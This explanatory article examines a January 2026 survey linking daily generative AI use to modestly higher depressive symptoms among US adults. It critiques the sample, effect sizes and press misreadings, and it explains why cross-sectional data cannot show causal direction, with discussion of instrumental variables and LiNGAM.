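# Does frequent AI use worsen depression, or do depressed people use AI more? The Mass General Brigham survey of January 2026

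## What the survey asked, found and was reported to say

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. As generative AI spread, researchers began to ask how it affects mental health, as they had with social media. In January 2026, a team led by Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, published a large survey on the question in the medical journal JAMA Network Open. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) found that US adults who use AI daily have somewhat more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability than those who do not.

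The survey was cross-sectional: each person answered questions about AI use and mood once, at the same sitting. A link in such data can arise in four ways. Frequent AI use may worsen mood. People whose mood is already low may turn to AI more often, which epidemiologists call reverse causation. A third factor, such as loneliness, may cause both the AI use and the symptoms (a confounder). Or the link may come partly from faulty measurement, for instance if people with depression overestimate how much they use technology. Perlis and colleagues write that their data fit the first two explanations equally well. In May, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed three waves of survey data as if they had come from a randomised trial, to test whether AI use leads to later depressive symptoms.

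### The sample and the questions

The data published in January 2026 came from wave 35 of the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP-50), a recurring survey of all 50 states and the District of Columbia that began as the COVID States Project. The wave ran from 20 April to 27 May 2025, and 20,847 adults took part. The researchers recruited them from online panels through PureSpectrum, a commercial firm that pools such panels, and all had opted in to a general opinion survey. The survey's general subject is a strength, since people with strong feelings about AI or their own mental health had no special reason to join.

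Statisticians call this a nonprobability sample. The survey did not draw participants at random from the population, so nobody can calculate how likely a given American was to be included, or how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. To compensate, Perlis and colleagues set quotas in each state for age, gender, and race and ethnicity. They then weighted the answers, counting people from underrepresented groups more and people from overrepresented groups less, until the sample resembled census figures on those traits and on education, region, and urban, suburban or rural residence.

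In their abstract, Perlis and colleagues describe the result as "nationally representative", which is too strong. Weighting can correct the mix of ages and education levels, but not differences in whatever leads some people to join survey panels. Of the participants, 26.5% scored in the range for at least moderate depression, which is high for a general population. The panels may attract unusually many people with symptoms, or people may admit to more symptoms on a screen. Perlis and colleagues cite earlier checks in which the project's results agreed with random-sample polls and administrative records. An unusual sample also biases an estimate of how many Americans use AI daily more than it biases a comparison between daily users and others within the sample, though it can affect both.

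The survey asked participants "How often do you use the following technologies or products?" For the item "Artificial intelligence (AI)", the seven possible answers were "never", "once or twice", monthly, weekly, more than weekly, "every day" and "multiple times a day". A second question asked whether they used AI for personal purposes, work or school, and they could choose any combination. Perlis and colleagues describe no question about which product people used, how long they spent on it, or what they talked to it about.

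People understand "AI" to mean different things. For *Americans and AI 2026*, a report from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand. Roughly one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction, and a few thought of search engines, or of computers and phones generally. Pew's *36% of Americans say they interact with AI at least several times* (2026) also reports that more than a third of adults believe they interact with AI at least several times a day, whereas only 16% use a chatbot that often. Perlis and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and repeated their question with terms such as "generative AI", with nearly identical results. This suggests that the wording made little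 difference, but it doesn't show whether a given daily user had long conversations with a chatbot or asked it for the occasional recipe.

They measured mood with three standard questionnaires:

- The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) lists nine symptoms of depression, among them thoughts of death or self-harm. For each, people mark how often it has troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more counts as at least moderate symptoms, and clinicians commonly treat it as the point at which to refer someone for treatment. It is a screening score and not a diagnosis.
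- The GAD-2 is a two-question screen for anxiety, with totals from 0 to 6. A score of 3 or more suggests generalised anxiety disorder.
- The BITe-5 (Brief Irritability Test) has five questions on irritability over the past two weeks, with totals from 5 to 30. Its designers tried to keep its overlap with depression and anger small.

### How large the difference is

More than half of the sample (54.4%) said they never used AI, and another 13.9% had used it once or twice. 5.1% used it every day and 5.3% several times a day. These two groups make up the 2,152 daily users, 10.3% of the sample (the percentages differ slightly because of rounding). Before any adjustment, daily users compare with everyone else as follows.

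| | Less than daily (18,695 people) | Daily (2,152 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean PHQ-9 score (0 to 27) | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 25.9% | 32.0% |
| Mean GAD-2 score (0 to 6) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Mean BITe-5 score (5 to 30) | 12.8 | 13.7 |

Daily users scored higher on all three questionnaires, by about the same amount relative to the length of each scale. But the two groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 61.5% of daily users and 48.5% of the rest. Household incomes of $100,000 or more were reported by 34.2% of daily users and 18.3% of the others. Daily users were also twice as likely to hold a graduate degree, and they were younger and more likely to live in cities. All of these traits can be related to depression, so the raw gap combines any effect of the traits with whatever is associated with AI use.

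Adjustment is the statistical attempt to separate the two. A linear regression fits an equation that predicts each person's score from several factors at once. Each factor's coefficient is the number of points by which scores differ between people who differ on that factor but are alike on the others. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age group, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and urban, suburban or rural residence. After this adjustment, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.55 to 1.62. People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than never-users (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.37).

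A point on the PHQ-9 is one symptom moving up one step, such as from no trouble sleeping to trouble on several days in two weeks. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average, was 6.7 in this sample, so the differences are small, at about 0.16 and 0.13 of a standard deviation. If you picked a daily user and a never-user at random, knowing which was which would help very little in guessing who had the higher score.

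The spread of scores, 6.7, is larger than the mean of 6.4, which can only happen on a scale like this if many people score near zero and a minority score very high. The one-point gap in average scores could therefore mean that nearly every daily user feels very slightly worse, or that a few feel much worse and the rest feel no different. The share of people above the threshold of 10 gives some idea of the upper end, where the raw difference is about six people in every hundred.

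For this threshold, Perlis and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.29, with an interval of 1.15 to 1.46, where 1 would mean no difference. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Among daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more and 68.0% did not, which gives odds of 0.47. Among the rest, the odds were 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives a raw odds ratio of about 1.35, slightly higher than the published figure.

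The ratio of 1.29 almost certainly compares daily users with everybody else, from never-users to people who use AI several times a week. Perlis and colleagues do not state this outright in the main text, but in their methods they split people into those who use AI at least daily and those who use it less, and the raw ratio from that split is close to 1.29. The 1.08 and 0.86 points, by contrast, are differences from never-users alone. The abstract gives all three figures in one sentence and names only non-users as the comparison, so a reader could easily think that all three use the same comparison group.

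Starting from 25.9%, an odds ratio of 1.29 raises the share of people with symptoms to about 31%, an increase of a fifth rather than 29%. The gap between the increase in odds and the increase in the share widens as the ratio grows, which matters for a ratio of about 1.5, discussed below, that reached the public as "50% more likely".

Perlis and colleagues also checked whether heavy internet use in general explained the AI results. They found a correlation of 0.00 between how often people used AI and how often they used social media, and adjusting for social media use did not change the AI results. The zero is a little odd, because AI use fell steeply with age in this survey and one would expect social media use to fall with age too, which by itself should produce a positive correlation. Taken at face value, the check rules out only this one confounder.

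### Purpose and age

The result that attracted most attention came when Perlis and colleagues added to their equation whether each person reported using AI for personal purposes, work or school. People who reported personal use scored 0.31 points higher on the PHQ-9 than otherwise similar people who did not (interval 0.10 to 0.52). The differences for work and school use were not statistically significant, meaning they could not be distinguished from zero.

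The results are too weak to show that personal use is bad for you and work use is harmless. A difference of 0.31 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Only 14.0% of the sample ticked work and 3.4% ticked school, against 38.2% for personal use, so the survey had less power to detect a difference for work or school use. Perlis and colleagues also report no test of whether the personal figure is larger than the work figure. If none of the people who never use AI ticked "personal use", then about 84% of those who had used AI did, which makes the personal-use group nearly the same as the group of all AI users.

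No one knows what the people who ticked it had in mind, either. In a commentary on the survey, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms* (2026), Jaewon Lee, a social welfare researcher at Inha University in South Korea, points out that the category could include idle curiosity, entertainment, requests for advice, the search for emotional support and long conversations, which have little in common psychologically. David Harley of the British Psychological Society likewise called the three categories "not very informative" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*.

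The age results are also easy to misread, partly because of the paper itself. Perlis and colleagues found no sign that the link between AI use and symptoms varied by gender, but it did vary by age, so they repeated the analysis within each age group. The link was significant at ages 25 to 44, with a difference of 1.22 points, and at 45 to 64, with a difference of 1.38 points. It was not significant at 18 to 24 or at 65 and over. The odds ratio for scoring 10 or more was 1.32 at ages 25 to 44 and 1.54 at 45 to 64.

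Yet according to the summary box at the start of the paper, the higher odds of depression occurred "particularly among younger users". That is hard to reconcile with the results, because the youngest adults showed no significant link and the largest estimate was for people aged 45 to 64. The phrase is defensible if "younger" means "under 65", but few readers will take it that way.

The survey also does not establish that AI use is harmless for young adults. It had 1,159 daily users aged 25 to 44 and 624 aged 45 to 64, but only 214 aged 18 to 24 and 155 aged 65 or over. A difference of one point could easily go undetected in the two smallest groups. The intervals for the two middle groups overlap widely (0.70 to 1.74 and 0.72 to 2.05), so there is no good reason to rank one above the other. The survey supports a link among adults aged 25 to 64, but whether there is one among younger or older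 adults remains uncertain.

### From "personal use" to "emotional support"

Much of the press coverage got the central caution right. Malay Mail (2026), carrying an agency report the day after publication, said it is not clear whether AI causes depression or depressed people seek out more digital interaction. *AI use linked to higher rates of depressive symptoms*, from KTVU, a television station in the San Francisco area, quoted a doctor who called correlation, rather than causation, the key takeaway. Most of the errors are in the details, and several come from the paper's own wording.

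Malay Mail described younger users as particularly vulnerable to the mental health effects, which is a fair paraphrase of the paper's summary box but a poor description of its results. The same story reported that daily users faced "significantly higher" rates of depression than occasional users. In a newspaper "significantly" means by a large amount, but a statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would seldom produce, and it can be tiny. Six in ten people in the comparison group never used AI at all, so it was also wrong to call them occasional users.

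Three reports misread the phrase "highest estimates". In the abstract, Perlis and colleagues write that they saw the highest estimates for personal use and for the two middle age groups. An estimate here is a regression coefficient, which measures the gap in symptoms between people who use AI in some way and people who do not, rather than the level of symptoms. (The 0.31 for personal use is also the smallest coefficient in the abstract, so it is puzzling to see it described as one of the highest.) HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms* (2026) reported the "highest levels of depressive symptoms" among personal users and people aged 25 to 64. KTVU wrote of the highest rates among people who used AI primarily for personal reasons, although participants could tick several purposes and nobody asked which was the main one. A summary from Harvard Kennedy School,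 where one of the paper's authors teaches, also mistook a gap for a level and placed the highest symptoms at ages 25 to 44, although the gap was larger at ages 45 to 64.

Suppose that adults under 25 have more depressive symptoms than any other age group, whether or not they use AI. Their average symptom level would be the highest, but their coefficient for AI use could still be zero.

Other accounts made comparisons that Perlis and colleagues did not. The Star's *Survey suggests link between chatbot dependency and depression* (2026), a story from the German news agency dpa, compared people who use AI for personal purposes several times a day with those who "restrict their AI use to the office". The paper does not make that comparison. It also does not measure dependency, which it mentions only in remarks about earlier research. Public Health Post's *AI-Generated Depression* described symptoms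 as "notably greater" where the paper said "modest", and gave thoughts of death or suicide as the example, though these are one of nine items in a total score. It also reported that daily users aged 45 to 64 were 50% more likely to have symptoms than peers who used AI less, but the 50% refers to odds. If a quarter of the less frequent users in that age group had symptoms, daily users would be about a third more likely to have them.

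MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds*, from a local news site in Pennsylvania, attributed to the researchers a "dose-response" relationship, meaning that symptoms rise step by step with use. Epidemiologists treat such a pattern as one sign, though a fallible one, that an exposure has an effect. But the heaviest users scored 0.86 points above never-users, while once-a-day users scored 1.08 points above them. The two intervals overlap too much to conclude that the heaviest users are better off, but there is no sign of a further rise where a dose response should be clearest. At most, symptoms increase somewhere between no use and daily use and then level off.

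The most consequential error concerns emotional support, which no question in the survey mentioned. MyChesCo nonetheless reported that daily users' personal reasons for turning to AI included getting advice and recommendations, working through decisions and "emotional support". This is wrong as a description of what the participants reported, because they had only ticked a box marked personal use, though it is a reasonable guess at what some people do with a chatbot.

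*Using AI for emotional advice causes depression, anxiety*, from the Pakistani broadcaster Geo News, presented emotional support as the subject of the whole study, whereas MyChesCo's gloss had given it as one possibility among several. It also reported the association as causal, in both the headline and the text. It said that 87.1% of the participants used AI for personal recommendations, emotional support and advice, but that figure is the share of *daily users* who ticked personal use. Those who did number 1,875, or 9% of the sample.

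Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, which unlike the January survey asked about specific uses, gives an idea of how inaccurate it is to equate personal use with emotional support. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of US adults said they use chatbots to search for information, 25% for fun or entertainment, and 20% each for medical advice and for diet and fitness information. For emotional support or advice the figure was 10%, and for companionship 4%. Even among people who use chatbots, only about one in five ever does so for emotional support. Those who do may well differ in mood from the rest, but the January survey cannot separate them out.

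Later research has asked directly about emotional support from AI, and headlines have again presented an association as a cause. On 2 December 2026 the Spanish news site Libertad Digital ran *El peligro de usar ChatGPT como psicólogo* (2026), a story whose full title translates as "The danger of using ChatGPT as a psychologist: it worsens depression in the young". It covered a different study, a survey by researchers at Rutgers and Harvard of 1,500 people aged 18 to 24, of whom 34% had at some time turned to an AI system for emotional support and 27% had done so in the past month. The headline writer added "worsens". The survey found that the most frequent users had more symptoms of depression and anxiety than those who didn't use AI for support. Young people who feel bad have more reason to look for support, so this pattern would appear even if the chatbots did nothing to their mood, or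 improved it a little.

### How common daily use is now

The January paper describes the spring of 2025, and AI use has grown a good deal since. In Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), 24% of adults reported daily use in February 2026: 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. Another 25% used chatbots less often, and 51% not at all. The two surveys used different panels and questions, so the difference between 10.3% and 24% is not a precise measure of growth. But the wording is unlikely to explain the increase, since "AI" is a broader term than "chatbot" and should, if anything, have produced the higher figure. Pew's own surveys also show growth, with the share of adults who use ChatGPT rising from 34% to 44% in a year.

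Daily use still varies with age in much the same way. In the January survey it was most common at ages 25 to 44, at 14%, and least common at 65 and over, at 4%. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with a high of 34% at ages 30 to 49 and a low of 7% at 65 and over. Now that about a quarter of adults use AI daily, even a one-point difference on the PHQ-9 would matter for public health if AI use caused it. The growth in daily use also makes it harder to apply the January figures to the present. In spring 2025, daily users were one adult in ten and were disproportionately well-off, highly educated and male. Today's daily users are a broader group, and the same survey could find a larger or smaller gap in symptoms among them.

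## Why one survey cannot show which came first

In the limitations section of their paper, Perlis and colleagues write that their results are "equally consistent" with either direction, and add that both ideas could be wrong. Their remark about the two directions is close to literally true, and a reader can check it with the paper's figures, though survey papers often include a sentence like this as a formality.

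### One table, two readings

The table below divides the sample by AI use and by whether each person scored 10 or higher on the PHQ-9. Perlis and colleagues report how many people did. The numbers for lower scores are calculated from their percentages, which imply that roughly 150 people had no score.

| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily AI users | 688 | about 1,460 |
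| Everyone else | 4,797 | about 13,720 |

The paper and the press coverage compare daily AI users with everyone else. Of the daily users, 32.0% have at least moderate depressive symptoms, against 25.9% of the others. The same data can also be grouped by symptoms. Of the 5,485 people with at least moderate symptoms, 12.5% use AI daily, against about 9.6% of people without them. "Adults with depressive symptoms are 30% more likely to use AI every day" would have been an accurate headline, but it would suggest that depression leads to AI use rather than the reverse.

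The raw odds ratio is the same whether it is calculated along the rows or down the columns. Along the rows it is 688/1,460 divided by 4,797/13,720. Down the columns it is 688/4,797 divided by 1,460/13,720. Both equal (688 × 13,720) / (1,460 × 4,797), or about 1.35. This is true of any table with two rows and two columns, so an odds ratio of this kind contains no information about direction.

A trait that affects both AI use and mood could explain the figures just as well, even if neither affects the other. Suppose 41% of daily users and 21% of everyone else have such a trait, and it raises the chance of at least moderate symptoms from 19.5% to 50%. Out of 100 daily users, 41 have the trait, and half of them (20.5) have symptoms. Of the 59 without it, 19.5% (11.5) have symptoms, for a total of 32.0. The same calculation for 100 other people gives 10.5 plus 15.4, or 25.9. These totals match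 the published percentages. The trait is hypothetical, and a real one may not have this strong an effect, but the table doesn't rule it out.

### A benefit that looks like a harm

The survey would also have found more symptoms among daily users if AI use *improved* their mood, as long as they felt bad enough to begin with. Imagine the gap in average PHQ-9 scores that would separate daily users from never-users if nobody used AI. The gap in the survey is that starting gap plus whatever AI use does to the people who use it. Perlis and colleagues found a gap of about 1 point, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Any of these combinations would produce it:

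| Gap if nobody used AI | Effect of AI use on daily users | Gap in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point worse | 1 point |
| 1 point | none | 1 point |
| 2 points | 1 point better | 1 point |
| –1 point | 2 points worse | 1 point |

In the third row, low mood leads people to use AI, which then removes half of the gap in mood, yet the survey still shows users 1 point worse off. In the last row, daily users would have been in a better mood than other people without AI, perhaps because they had better jobs or health, and AI use does twice as much harm as the survey suggests. Adjusting for income and education should remove part of any such advantage, but not all of it.

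Patterns like the one in the third row are common in medicine. VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, gives the example of antidepressants in *Can Sophisticated Study Designs With Regression Analyses of Observational Data Provide Causal Inferences?* (2020). Antidepressants may be associated with depressive symptoms because of what the drugs do, but also because people with worse symptoms are more likely to take them. A survey could therefore find that people on antidepressants are more depressed than others even if the drugs work. VanderWeele concludes that typical cross-sectional studies cannot provide evidence of causation, because researchers cannot separate the two directions of effect.

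Reverse causation can even make something deadly look protective. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide to clinical research for kidney transplant specialists, describes a survey that asks people whether they smoke now and whether they have ever had lung cancer. People who develop lung cancer may lose their taste for cigarettes and cut down, so the survey could find less cancer among current smokers.

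A reader may have good reasons to think one explanation more likely than the others, from experiments or from knowledge of how depression works. But when several explanations predict the same table, seeing the table should not change their relative plausibility.

### Why adjustment and a large sample do not help

The regression in the January paper has depression on the left-hand side:

PHQ-9 score = constant + *b* × AI use + terms for age, gender, income and so on + error

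An equation like this describes how the numbers vary together, not whether the things on the right produce the thing on the left. The researchers chose which variable to put on the left, and they could have swapped AI use and PHQ-9 score. In ordinary least-squares regression, with AI use as a single numerical scale, the swapped equation gives exactly the same p-value, though *b* has different units. The p-value is the same because both versions depend on the correlation between AI use and symptoms that remains after adjusting for the other factors.

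Perlis and colleagues also ran a regression with daily AI use as the outcome, to see which kinds of people use AI most. Its predictors were the traits they adjusted for elsewhere, such as age and income. If they had added the PHQ-9 depression score, the same data would have produced a paper about depression as a predictor of AI use. Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) state in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* that a method using only the covariances of two variables (how strongly they vary together) cannot favor one causal direction over the other.

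Adjustment removes only the part of the link between AI use and depression that the measured traits produce. If two women of the same age and income differ in mood, and the one who feels worse turns to a chatbot, she adds as much to the adjusted link as to the raw one. A positive coefficient can therefore have several explanations. *Usefulness of Mendelian Randomization in Observational Epidemiology* lists five, including a correct estimate of the effect, an underestimate caused by measurement error, an overestimate caused by a confounder, and no effect.

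Measuring more traits would create another problem, because researchers would have to decide which ones to adjust for. Suppose the survey had asked about loneliness. If loneliness is a confounder, researchers should adjust for it. But if AI use makes people lonely and loneliness then makes them depressed, it is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, and adjusting for it would hide the harm they were looking for. Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross‐Sectional Studies*, a tutorial for health researchers, that when a study measures everything at once, it is often unclear which variables are confounders and which are mediators. Even income, which Perlis and colleagues did adjust for, is ambiguous, because a low income can make people depressed, but depression can also make them lose their jobs.

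The choice of sample can also create or hide a link. Baumeister and colleagues recall that early in the pandemic, studies suggested that smoking protected people against Covid-19. The studies had sampled hospital patients, and those without Covid-19 were there for some other reason, often a disease caused by smoking. Online survey panels could have a milder version of this problem. If enthusiasm for technology and low mood each made people more likely to join, low mood would be unusually common among the members who cared little for technology. That would tend to shrink a link between AI use and depression rather than create one, but nobody knows how large the distortion is.

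The large sample of 20,847 people makes the estimate of the link more precise, but it does not show which came first. It reduces the error that comes from questioning some people rather than others. Even if the survey had included every adult in the United States, and so had no such error, the result could be explained just as well by AI use worsening mood, low mood leading people to use AI more, or something else causing both. The small p-value has the same limit. It is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if AI use and symptoms were unrelated, so it helps show whether there is a link, but not what causes it.

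### Two weeks of symptoms and a habit without a date

The wording of the questions may suggest which came first, but it doesn't settle it. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, while the AI question was about how often people use AI in general. A habit takes time to form, so perhaps the AI use came first.

The depression questions covered the past two weeks, but the symptoms people reported could have begun much earlier. Someone who has been depressed on and off for ten years and someone who became depressed last month can both score 14. The AI question had no time frame, so "every day" could describe a habit of two years or ten days. Anyone whose depression began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 was depressed before they could have used it. The survey did not identify these people, and Perlis and colleagues name pre-existing psychiatric diagnoses as a confounder they could not exclude.

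Baumeister and colleagues point out that the share of people who have a condition at any one time, which is what a single survey measures, depends on both how often people develop it and how long it lasts. In a stable population, the odds of being depressed at any time equal the rate at which well people become depressed multiplied by the average length of an episode. If daily users became depressed as often as other people, but their episodes lasted eight months on average instead of six, the odds ratio would be 1.33, almost the raw figure in the January survey. AI use would then not have caused new depression, but it might have slowed recovery, for instance by replacing a visit to a doctor. Or the longer episodes might have come first and given people more time to take up AI.

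Saying that AI use worsens mood means that the same person feels worse than they would without it, but the survey compared different people at a single point in time. *Description, prediction and causation*, a methodological article on research into child development, explains that one measurement cannot show how far the differences between people are lasting traits and how far they are passing states. The daily users with high scores may always have tended towards low mood, or they may have been having a bad fortnight.

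### What a single survey can do

Baumeister and colleagues consider cross-sectional studies well suited to description, such as estimating how common a condition is and in which groups. The January survey is useful for describing who used AI daily in spring 2025 and how their symptoms differed from other people's, subject to the usual doubts about an online panel.

A single survey can also provide evidence against particular explanations. Perlis and colleagues found that heavy social media use did not account for the link. Comparing kinds of AI use can help too. If people who used AI only for office work showed the same gap in symptoms as people who talked to it every evening, the search for comfort would be a poor explanation, since few people do office work for comfort. A larger gap among the evening talkers would be harder to interpret, because it would fit both the view that lonely people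 seek out chatbots and the view that long conversations with chatbots make people lonely.

The easiest improvement would be to ask about the past. VanderWeele makes an exception to his conclusion about cross-sectional data for studies that assess the exposure and the confounders retrospectively, and Baumeister and colleagues describe surveys that reconstruct the order of events from people's histories. It would have helped a good deal to ask when people began using AI daily, whether they had already had a period of depression before then, and what they first wanted it for.

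Answers about which came first would need careful interpretation. People who feel low may remember the past as darker than it was, which would make depression seem to come first more often than it did. People who have read that chatbots harm mental health may date their depression from the month they signed up, which would make AI use seem to come first too often. Someone who started using AI out of curiosity may not have noticed that they were also lonely at the time. But chatbot accounts usually keep dated histories, so participants could at least look up when they started, and even rough answers would have been better than none.

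### Instrumental variables

Economists and epidemiologists have a way to estimate an effect without measuring every confounder. They look for an instrumental variable, something that changes how many people use AI but has no other connection with their mood. Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, set out three conditions:

- Relevance: the instrument goes together with the exposure, here AI use.
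- Independence: the instrument and the outcome, here depressive symptoms, have no common causes that the analysis leaves uncontrolled.
- Exclusion restriction: the instrument affects the outcome only through the exposure.

Suppose half of the survey's participants lived in places where, for some reason unrelated to mood, 12% of people used AI daily, and the other half in places where 8% did. Suppose too that the average PHQ-9 score was 0.04 points higher in the places with more daily users. If the places differed only in AI use, the extra 4 percentage points of daily users must account for the whole difference, so daily use would raise a user's score by 0.04 points ÷ 0.04, or 1 point. Low mood could not explain the result, because mood did not affect where people lived.

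Dividing by 0.04 also multiplies every error by 25. If places with more AI use had slightly more depression for some other reason, by another 0.04 points, the estimate would double to 2 points. Chance adds an even larger error. With 20,847 people in two equal groups and a standard deviation of 6.7, the difference between the group averages has a margin of error of about 0.18 points, which the division increases to about 4.5 points. So even a perfect instrument of this strength could not have detected a 1-point effect in the January survey.

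An instrument can still reverse a conclusion. *There Is No Place Like Home*, a study of public home care for older people, first used a plain regression and found that people who received care scored 0.15 points higher on a depression scale than those who did not. It then used the local rules on who qualifies for care as an instrument and found that care lowered scores by 2.6 points. This is an example of the hidden benefit in the third row of the table. The size of the estimate is somewhat suspicious, since the average score was only 2.5. But an instrument typically estimates the effect on people whose treatment depends on it, and frail people who only just qualify for care may start well above the average.

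In the spring of 2025, any American adult with an internet connection could open a chatbot, so no eligibility rule or anything like it determined who used AI. Researchers who study AI and similar technologies have had to use weaker instruments. In *Mobile internet use, physical exercise and depression levels*, the instrument for a person's mobile internet use is the share of other people in the same village or neighbourhood who are online. One person's depression cannot change that share. This deals with reverse causation but not with shared causes, because well-connected neighbourhoods may also have more jobs or better clinics. A survey that used neighbours' AI use as its instrument would have the same weakness. Walker and colleagues warn that where people live is often far from random, and that when an instrument does not meet its conditions, the result can be more biased than one from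 ordinary adjustment.

The closest existing attempt shows how hard the conditions are to meet. In *AI Health Services and Health Satisfaction Across Socioeconomic Groups in South Korea*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a one-time survey of 15,000 people to examine whether using AI health services, such as exercise coaches and diet apps, makes people more satisfied with their health. Their instrument was the rate of use among a person's "peers", meaning other participants in the same bands for age, education, income, region and disability. They estimated that using such a service raises satisfaction by 0.74 points on a four-point scale.

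That is a full standard deviation, a large effect for a diet app. The likely reason is that the peers are people with similar characteristics rather than actual friends or colleagues, so the instrument comes almost entirely from a person's own age band, schooling, income, region and disability. All of these affect health directly. The analysis controls for them, but some of its categories are coarser than those used to define the peer groups. For instance, it splits education into two levels where the peer groups use four, so any effect of schooling on health that the two levels miss can end up in the estimate for AI. When the researchers built the instrument from similar people in other regions, the estimate rose from 0.74 to 1.20. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test the exclusion restriction directly and that peer use may capture health literacy or attitudes to technology.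 They ask readers to treat the results as associations.

Genes could serve as an instrument for testing whether depression leads to AI use, since moods and habits cannot change the genes a person was born with. If people with a higher genetic risk of depression used AI more, that would be evidence that symptoms come first. But the same genetic variants might also affect AI use through sleep, sociability or schooling. VanderWeele thinks the assumptions behind such studies can be violated as easily as those behind ordinary regression.

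### Direction from the shape of the data

Some statisticians have tried to infer the direction of an effect from data collected at one point in time, without an instrumental variable. Shimizu and colleagues proposed one such method, LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model). It relies on the fact that the errors can show different patterns depending on the direction of the effect, even when the correlation is the same.

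Two coins can illustrate the idea, although LiNGAM itself assumes continuous variables. Each coin scores 1 for heads and –1 for tails. The first coin is the cause, and the second stands for everything else that influences the effect. The effect is the sum of the two scores, so it is –2, 0 or 2. The best straight-line prediction of the effect from the cause is the first coin's score. The error is the second coin's score, which can be 1 or –1 whatever the cause was.

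We can also predict in the wrong direction, from the effect to the cause. The best prediction is half the effect. If the effect is 2, both coins were heads, the prediction is 1, and the error is zero. If the effect is –2, the error is again zero. But if the effect is 0, the coins differed, the prediction is 0, and the error is 1 or –1. The size of the error therefore depends on the predictor. A correlation would not detect this, because the positive and negative errors cancel out. As *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains, least-squares errors are always uncorrelated with the predictor, so LiNGAM has to test for full statistical independence.

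The asymmetry disappears when all the variables follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. When the regression runs in the wrong direction, from effect to cause, the predictor and the error are both mixtures of the same independent influences. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) applies the Darmois–Skitovich theorem to this case, under which two such mixtures can be independent only if the influences they share are normal. Depression scores are far from normally distributed, so the January data might seem suited to this method.

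Rosenström, Jokela and colleagues tried this on a similar question, whether poor sleep causes depression or the reverse, in *Pairwise Measures of Causal Direction in the Epidemiology of Sleep Problems* (2012). They first tested the method on a case where the answer is known, since parents' social and economic status affects their children's and not the other way round. Each of the three versions they tested picked the right direction in at least 99.9% of 2,000 random resamples of the data.

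The results for depression were much less reassuring. In a Finnish sample of about 1,700 people, the main version of the method gave poor sleep as the cause of depression in 98.6% of resamples. When the researchers used a different depression questionnaire with nearly the same people, it gave depression as the cause of poor sleep in 100% of resamples. In an American sample of 6,640 people, the main version gave poor sleep as the cause in every resample, while a simpler version based on how lopsided the distributions are gave depression every time. A method of this kind can therefore give the same answer in nearly every resample and still be wrong.

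Rosenström and colleagues suggest that the two questionnaires capture different things because one is better at detecting mild symptoms, and they tentatively conclude that poor sleep causes mild low mood. They may be right, but 22.8% of people reported no symptoms on the other questionnaire, and its data clearly violated the method's assumptions. Many PHQ-9 scores are also close to zero, so they may well cause the same problem. Bozcuk and Alemdar (2024), in *Solving the puzzle of quality of life in cancer*, applied LiNGAM to data from 469 cancer patients and got a plainly wrong result, that the type of cancer influences the patient's sex.

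In any case, LiNGAM's assumptions fit AI use and mood poorly. It assumes that effects are linear and run in only one direction, which rules out a loop in which low mood leads to AI use and AI use lowers mood further. It also assumes there are no hidden confounders, which is one of the main points in dispute. In simulations, Rosenström and colleagues found that their methods worked well despite coarse answer categories and random measurement error, but some became biased when a hidden confounder was strong. *Bayesian estimation of possible causal direction in the presence of latent confounders* (2013) presents a variant that allows for any number of hidden confounders but still requires linear effects. Shimizu and colleagues note that observational data can show that such a model's assumptions are wrong but never fully confirm them, and that only a controlled experiment can verify which way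 an effect runs.

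## The case that frequent AI use worsens mood

Perlis has never said that the January survey shows harm. Snaith (2026), in a newsletter for Medical News Today, quotes him as saying, "We don't know if it is cause, effect, or neither." But he is plainly worried. *AI and Mental Health* (Perlis, 2026), his slides for clinicians, follows the survey's result with a slide headed "How worried?" that has three lines: anecdote is not epidemiology, cross-sectional is not causal, and "But…".

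Perlis told NBC News that the risk is that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were not designed for social or mental health support, according to Craig Cox in Experience Life's *PUMPING IRONY*. He also told Medical News Today that he worries about people using AI as a substitute for social interaction. But MyChesCo reports his view that chatbots may help people who have no access to talk therapy, provided that they are carefully designed and monitored and, ideally, that a human therapist is involved.

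Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Columbia Magazine that people should not rely on chatbots for emotional support at all. More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help, according to *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026).

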